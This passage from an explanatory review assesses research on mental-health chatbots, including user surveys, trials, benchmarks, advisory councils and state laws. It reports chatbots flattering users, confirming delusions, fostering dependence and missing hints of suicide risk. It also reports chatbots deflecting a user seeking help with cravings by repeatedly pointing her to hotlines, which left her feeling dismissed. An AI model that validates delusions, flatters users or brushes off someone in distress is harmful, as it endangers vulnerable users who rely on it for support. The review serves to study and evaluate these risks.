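Jane, another character whose story resembles Dayo's, is recovering from alcohol dependence and asks for help with cravings. The chatbot twice tells her to contact a professional or a hotline, and she feels dismissed. Many developers would consider that reply the safe one, but a chatbot that refers people elsewhere needs to keep the conversation going.

The study can't show how often chatbots harm people, because everyone recruited through the main survey platform had to report a bad experience to qualify. The accounts also can't show that chatbots caused the harm. Someone whose depression is getting worse may turn to a chatbot more often and also take its replies harder, and would then describe the same events even if the chatbot had made no difference. The survey also offered ready-made answers such as "gaslighting" and "manipulation", which may have influenced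 how people described what happened. The study is strong as a list of what can go wrong, and asking patients instead of starting from existing theories turned up harms, such as being refused an answer, that experts might have overlooked.

### Following users for months

People who recall one bad conversation may leave out how they came to depend on the chatbot. Vecchione and colleagues followed 18 American adults who were already using general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. The researchers held interviews and focus groups over six months, and eight participants kept a diary for four weeks, recording conversations soon after having them.

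As in *The Typing Cure*, most participants had started with work, study or planning and moved on to personal matters without deciding to. One noticed only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Another couldn't afford $200 for therapy, or even the reduced rate that an online therapy company offered. Participants valued having someone, or something, that listened immediately and didn't judge. They also described dependence and one-sided validation, and many kept using chatbots despite these worries.

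Vecchione and her co-authors blame both the shortage of care and commercial design that keeps people talking. The interviews support the first explanation better than the second. A lonely person with no therapist might keep returning to any tool that helped a little, whether or not its maker had designed it to hold their attention. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to change the design for some users and compare how long they and other users stayed. The study also left out people who had tried a chatbot for support and stopped before recruitment began, and their experiences might have been different.

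### Reports of delusions

Far more serious accounts come from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots have damaged their own or a relative's mental health. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026), Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, most of them based at King's College London, analysed 185 reports that the group collected between August 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 95 came from the users themselves and 90 from relatives, partners or others who knew them.

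Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious, and in 50 of the 102, the chatbot had reportedly confirmed the person's beliefs. Over half of all the reports mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned a relationship breakdown, and 17% mentioned a job loss. Four described a death by suicide.

These figures are less reliable than they look. The clinicians worked in pairs from short written accounts, with no diagnoses to check against. They agreed in only 71% of cases on whether delusions were present, before a third rater settled the disagreements. The form for relatives and friends didn't ask about past psychiatric diagnoses, so the low overall share of reports that mentioned one (32%) is weak evidence that chatbots mostly unsettle people who were previously well. Among people reporting on themselves, 55% mentioned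 one.

Morrin and colleagues say their data can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots cause it. They treat the reports as an early warning, much as drug regulators treat reports of suspected side effects. In the reports that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it also introduced memory across conversations. However, the number of users was also growing, and the researchers note that this alone might explain the cluster.

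### What the trials found

Randomised trials can show whether a chatbot causes a change in its users, because chance decides who gets it. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth built to provide therapy. They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list.

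Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot helped users, but the trial compared them with people on a waiting list, which makes benefits easier to find. People on a waiting list receive no attention and know they are missing out, whereas the Therabot group also got daily prompts. Some of the improvement may have come from expecting help and checking in every day. Nicholas Jacobson, who works on the project, said that nothing replaces in-person care, but that the United States has only one available provider for about every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety.

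*Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a larger and longer randomised trial of a maternal health chatbot, with 400 participants. After 12 months, the two groups differed by 0.10 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 0.23 points on a 27-point depression scale, which is far too small for anyone to notice. Sleep and emergency visits didn't change either.

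The two results are compatible. Therabot's users had a diagnosed disorder or a high risk of one, and the program was built to treat such disorders. A chatbot about pregnancy and motherhood has a broader purpose, and if most of the women had few symptoms at the start, there was little to improve. The Therabot result therefore gives more support to the claim that a specialised chatbot can help people who are unwell than to the claim that handing out chatbots will improve a population's mental health.

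Results from other trials are similarly mixed. The meta-analysis *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* covers chatbots that deliver a therapy aimed at unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. Across ten studies, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect that varied a good deal between studies. They had practically no effect on anxiety in the eight studies that measured it. A later trial by Anat Schoshani and others found signs of a benefit for anxiety. Its investigators thought the chatbot was best suited to early help or to use alongside other care, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

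Most of this evidence concerns purpose-built programs, while the people in De Choudhury's studies mainly use ChatGPT. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant because it included ChatGPT. This pilot randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. With about 60 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a fairly large difference.

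Trials of this size are also very unlikely to detect the harms that Morrin and his co-authors describe. If 100 people used a chatbot in a trial and none came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. ChatGPT has about 900 million users a week. If it seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, that would be 9,000 people. A trial would need about 300,000 participants using the chatbot to have a good chance of including at least one such case.

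## Tests of chatbots and the safeguards De Choudhury asks for

A trial large enough to detect rare harms may never happen, but researchers can look for dangerous replies without putting anyone at risk. They can give a chatbot exam questions or have another program simulate a patient, and repeat the test on every new model. De Choudhury and her colleagues released three such tests in 2024 and 2025. The models did only moderately well, though several of the main figures are poorly supported.

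### A licensing exam for counsellors

Nguyen, Taher and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Align with Core Mental Health Counseling Competencies?*, built CounselingBench from mock versions of a licensing exam for mental health counsellors in the United States. It has 1,612 multiple-choice questions about 138 cases and covers five competencies:

- intake, assessment and diagnosis;
- treatment planning;
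- counselling skills and interventions;
- professional practice and ethics;
- core counselling attributes, such as awareness of how one's own religious beliefs might affect a client.

The team tested 22 models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, eight versions of Meta's Llama, and 13 models with extra training on medical text. The real exam's pass mark varies, so the researchers used an average of 63%. Six models passed without seeing any worked examples, and GPT-4o did best with 78%. On average, the models with extra medical training scored 4.2 percentage points lower than the general models they started from.

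GPT-4o answered 81% of questions on intake and diagnosis correctly, but only 61% of those on core counselling attributes. The gap is only weak evidence that chatbots have textbook knowledge but lack interpersonal skills, because just 23 questions covered those attributes. GPT-4o got 14 of them right, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The two psychiatrists who sorted the questions by competency also disagreed on 767 of them, and a third clinician decided those.

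Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of the expert level of 90%. They took that figure from other medical tests, not from counsellors answering these questions. The mock exams were freely available online, so the answers may have been in some models' training data.

### Advice about psychiatric drugs

People describe side effects in their own words rather than choosing from a list of answers. Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues (2024), in *Lived Experience Not Found*, therefore tested nine models on Psych-ADR, a set of 239 Reddit posts from 2019 that mention psychiatric drugs. Two doctors and a medical student judged that 133 of the posts described an adverse drug reaction, a harmful or unpleasant effect of a medicine.

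Claude 3 Opus was the best at detecting these reactions, with 77% accuracy, but it also wrongly reported one in 42% of the posts that had none. Claude 3 Haiku made this mistake in 97% of them. These errors matter because someone who wrongly blames a symptom on their medication may stop taking it. When the models had to name the type of reaction, the top score was 74%, barely better than the 70% they would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

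The team then compared the models' advice with that of one doctor, who wrote a reply to each of the 133 posts. They used GPT-4o to split each model's reply into separate suggestions and check whether each one agreed with the doctor's reply. The often-quoted figure of 70.86% agreement is the score of the best model, OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical version of Llama 3. The other eight scored between 55% and 65%. Most mismatches were general tips about things like sleep and diet that didn't deal with the drug.

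The researchers also found the models' advice about 12% less actionable than the doctor's, but this result depends heavily on the scoring. A model's suggestion counted as practical only if it agreed with the doctor's reply, while the doctor's own suggestions agreed by definition. About 63% of GPT-4o's suggestions agreed with the doctor, and 59% both agreed and were practical. So nearly all the suggestions that agreed were practical, compared with 83% of the doctor's. The models lost points mostly for disagreeing with one doctor, and another psychiatrist might have disagreed with that doctor too.

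### Simulated patients

Multi-turn evaluation, which tests a chatbot over a whole conversation, can show whether a model asks questions before giving advice, as a good clinician does. In *Reasoning Is Not All You Need*, Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues (2025) turned 181 psychiatric cases from medical exam questions into simulated patients played by GPT-4o. The patients differed in personality, knowledge of health and goals, and they revealed a fact about their case only when the chatbot asked about it. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason step by step before answering, each held 1,142 conversations with these patients.

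Both models named the exact diagnosis about 31% of the time. They got the broad category right more often, in 68% of conversations for o1 and 64% for R1. The team didn't test human clinicians on the same patients, so it is hard to judge how bad 31% is. The software may have lowered the score by moving each conversation to its next stage after five turns, whether or not the model had asked enough to tell two similar disorders apart.

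Longer conversations had worse results. R1's exact accuracy was about 30% lower when it sent 10 to 15 messages than when it sent five. But nobody assigned the lengths at random, and a puzzling case probably takes more questions.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, avoided this problem by scoring each turn of a conversation. Across 810 conversations with nine chatbots, the replies became more concerning as the conversation went on. But the simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure, so the finding is about chatbots under sustained pressure and may not hold for every long chat.

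### How newer models do

The three Georgia Tech tests used models from 2024 or early 2025 (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Claude 3, o1 and R1), and their makers have since released much stronger ones. The 2026 conference version of the simulated-patient study still gives the figure of about 31%, but that figure doesn't show what chatbots can do today.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 newer and older models on 200 simulated people, most of them at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. GPT-5.5 scored highest overall, with 99 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest for handling risk, with 96. Most models were supportive and showed sound clinical judgement. They differed mainly in whether they asked the follow-up questions that reveal how much danger a person is in. The average score for this was 80 and the lowest was 22. Making models reason for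 longer did not improve results on average, which supports the claim in the title of the Georgia Tech paper.

In K-Bench, GPT-4o both played the patients and marked the replies. Its marks matched the clinicians' consensus 94% of the time, which is reassuring. The check on whether the patients were realistic is weaker, because the team compared them only with real users who were not at risk. One of the main authors now works at OpenAI, whose model came first overall.

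Tests with simulated teenagers gave much worse results. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and simulated users aged 13 to 17, based on 106 scenarios written by clinicians. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety criteria. When the researchers added an instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety, the failure rate fell to 24.9%. The rate for emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But when a teenager only hinted at suicide, the chatbots failed 52% of the time with or without the instruction.

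The two studies conflict less than their totals suggest. K-Bench's overall score includes many things that models now do well, and its weakest area, following up signs of danger, is similar to what the chatbots in SAFE-Teen kept failing at. Mock and colleagues also used the versions that companies offer to software developers, so consumer apps with extra filters and parental controls may do better.

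### Whether these tests measure care

Exams and simulations can't show whether a chatbot's users get better or worse. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which De Choudhury wrote with 15 others, addresses this limitation. It reviewed 135 papers on mental health from the main conferences on language technology. Half relied only on technical measures such as accuracy. More than half had no human evaluation, and 29% of those with one involved no mental health experts.

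Arnaout and colleagues propose judging a tool by its purpose, which may be to assess people, to treat or support them, or to summarise information for professionals. For each purpose they ask about validity, reliability, implementation and maintenance. The table applies their questions about treatment and support to the three Georgia Tech tests.

| | What to ask about a chatbot that offers support | What the three tests measured |
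|---|---|---|
| Validity | Do people's symptoms and daily lives improve, without adverse effects? | Exam answers, agreement with one doctor, diagnoses |
| Reliability | Does it work equally well over time and across cultures? | Differences by simulated personality and health literacy |
| Implementation | Do people find it acceptable and use it as intended? | Nothing |
| Maintenance | Do the benefits last, and do new risks appear? | Nothing |

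By this standard, De Choudhury's own tests cover only a small part of what matters. They are still useful for finding faults, because a chatbot that fails to notice that a simulated patient is suicidal is likely to miss it in a real one. But a good score is much weaker evidence that the chatbot helps anyone.

The framework is harder to apply to a product that changes every few months, because a company may have replaced a model by the time a year-long trial of it ends. Companies could run simulations on every release and reserve trials for claims that a chatbot benefits its users, but they would still have to decide which results are good enough, because the framework has no pass marks for its questions.

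### What her papers recommend

Since the "safety-first" article of 2023, De Choudhury has consistently asked in her papers for clinicians to stay in charge. Nguyen and colleagues want human oversight before anyone uses these models in real counselling, and they warn against using CounselingBench scores to justify replacing counsellors. They also recommend training models on varied, real counselling data, because training on medical text helped so little.

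*Lived Experience Not Found* argues that chatbots should take account of a patient's circumstances. It also warns developers against making them seem more human, because people may then trust a chatbot even when it is wrong.

The papers are less definite about what to do in a crisis. Belanger (2025) points out in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* that the 2023 article noted that therapy chatbots detected suicidal behaviour only about half the time. When a chatbot does detect it, a bare warning or hotline number can leave the person feeling dismissed, so the chatbot should also ask about the danger and keep talking while the person seeks human help.

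De Choudhury and two Georgia Tech colleagues won 2025 Google Academic Research Awards for projects on AI, trust and safety. According to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Look to Maker Safer AI Through Google Awards*, their questions include when a model should stop responding and refer someone to a professional, and which groups are most at risk from harmful advice.

### What she has said in public

De Choudhury has been more positive about chatbot companionship in interviews than her papers might suggest. In April 2025, she told the New York Times that for people without human company, a bond with a machine "can be better than not having any connection at all". This is plausible for lonely people, but it is hard to reconcile with the warning about humanlike chatbots. A developer could try to follow both by reminding users that they are talking to a program, though the reminder might make the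 conversation less comforting.

Her most detailed comments on policy concern social media. In September 2026, she spoke to Georgia Tech about a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and 47 state attorneys general. Meta agreed to set daily time limits for users under 18, silence notifications during school hours and remove children under 13, among other changes. De Choudhury called this a reasonable start, but said whether limiting screen time helps was "not a settled question", because how teenagers spend that time also matters. She expected teenagers shut out at night to move to TikTok or elsewhere unless other companies adopted similar limits.

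She also wanted regulators to look beyond harm to mental health. Companies such as Meta use people's data to train AI models, and she argued that minors can't meaningfully consent to this. She recommended a federal right, similar to the European Union's, to have one's data deleted from social media sites and other online profiles. Such a right would help most before training begins, since deleting a post doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

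Her own tests have also used people's data without asking them, such as the Reddit posts in Psych-ADR. But testing a model on 239 anonymised posts is a much smaller intrusion than training a commercial one on millions of teenagers' accounts.

In January 2026, De Choudhury moderated a discussion summarised in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. The panellists proposed limiting the length of conversations, resetting a chatbot's memory every day and connecting users with crisis services at any sign of distress. Moderating the event doesn't mean that she endorses these proposals.

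### Advising OpenAI

De Choudhury also advises the company behind ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI launched its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI with eight members:

- David Bickham, who studies young people's use of media at Boston Children's Hospital;
- Mathilde Cerioli, chief scientific officer of everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with children and AI;
- Munmun De Choudhury;
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College who also co-founded a company that makes digital games for mental health;
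- Sara Johansen, founder of Stanford's Digital Mental Health Clinic;
- David Mohr, who studies digital treatments at Northwestern University;
- Andrew Przybylski, a professor of human behaviour and technology;
- Robert Ross, a paediatrician by training and former head of a health foundation.

A later version of the announcement, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), names only six members. It omits Johansen and Przybylski without giving a reason. According to Georgia Tech's *Professor to Advise OpenAI on Improving Well-Being Through ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI invited De Choudhury for her knowledge of how digital resources affect young people's mental health.

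The council's job is to advise OpenAI, ask it questions and help it define healthy interactions with AI. Its members discuss how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations and what safeguards it needs, but OpenAI says it remains responsible for its own decisions. The company had already consulted some members individually about parental controls, and it says they influenced which controls came first and the tone of messages to parents. OpenAI doesn't say what any one member recommended, so it's impossible to judge De Choudhury's influence on ChatGPT from the announcement.

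Belanger criticised the council for having no suicide prevention expert. The month before, dozens of such experts had urged OpenAI to consult people who know what works in preventing suicide, and a lawsuit had alleged that ChatGPT acted as a teenager's "suicide coach". De Choudhury has studied suicidal ideation for years, but she is a computer scientist and has not treated patients. OpenAI's announcement partly addresses the criticism by describing a separate group of clinicians and researchers who help shape and test the model's behaviour and whose work includes crisis intervention. That group may well influence ChatGPT's replies to suicidal users more than the council does, but the council still has no specialist when it discusses broader policy.

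De Choudhury's research has other ties to the industry. A Microsoft programme for research on AI models supported all three Georgia Tech tests, alongside public and charitable grants. The unflattering results suggest that this support did not bias the findings in the industry's favour. Still, company money can affect which questions researchers ask, and De Choudhury now studies the safety of products whose makers she advises or receives funding from. Tests that other teams can repeat are the best protection against such influence, and her group has released the code for CounselingBench and Psych-ADR.

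### Comparison with state laws

American states have begun to require some safeguards by law. According to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by an advisory body to Virginia's legislature, more than 30 states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had passed laws by the end of July. Most of the laws aim to reduce emotional dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, and ten have specific provisions for minors. These aims overlap with De Choudhury's concerns about crises and young people. She goes further in her papers, asking for clinicians to be involved and for evidence that users get better.

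JCOTS also found little reason to regulate companion chatbots separately from general-purpose ones that people use for company. De Choudhury's research supports this, since most of the harmful experiences her team collected involved ChatGPT. The report recommends that Virginia legally require companies to disclose more about their products, partly because social media companies' voluntary commitments have mostly failed to reduce harm. OpenAI's advisory council has the same weakness, since the company is free to ignore its advice.
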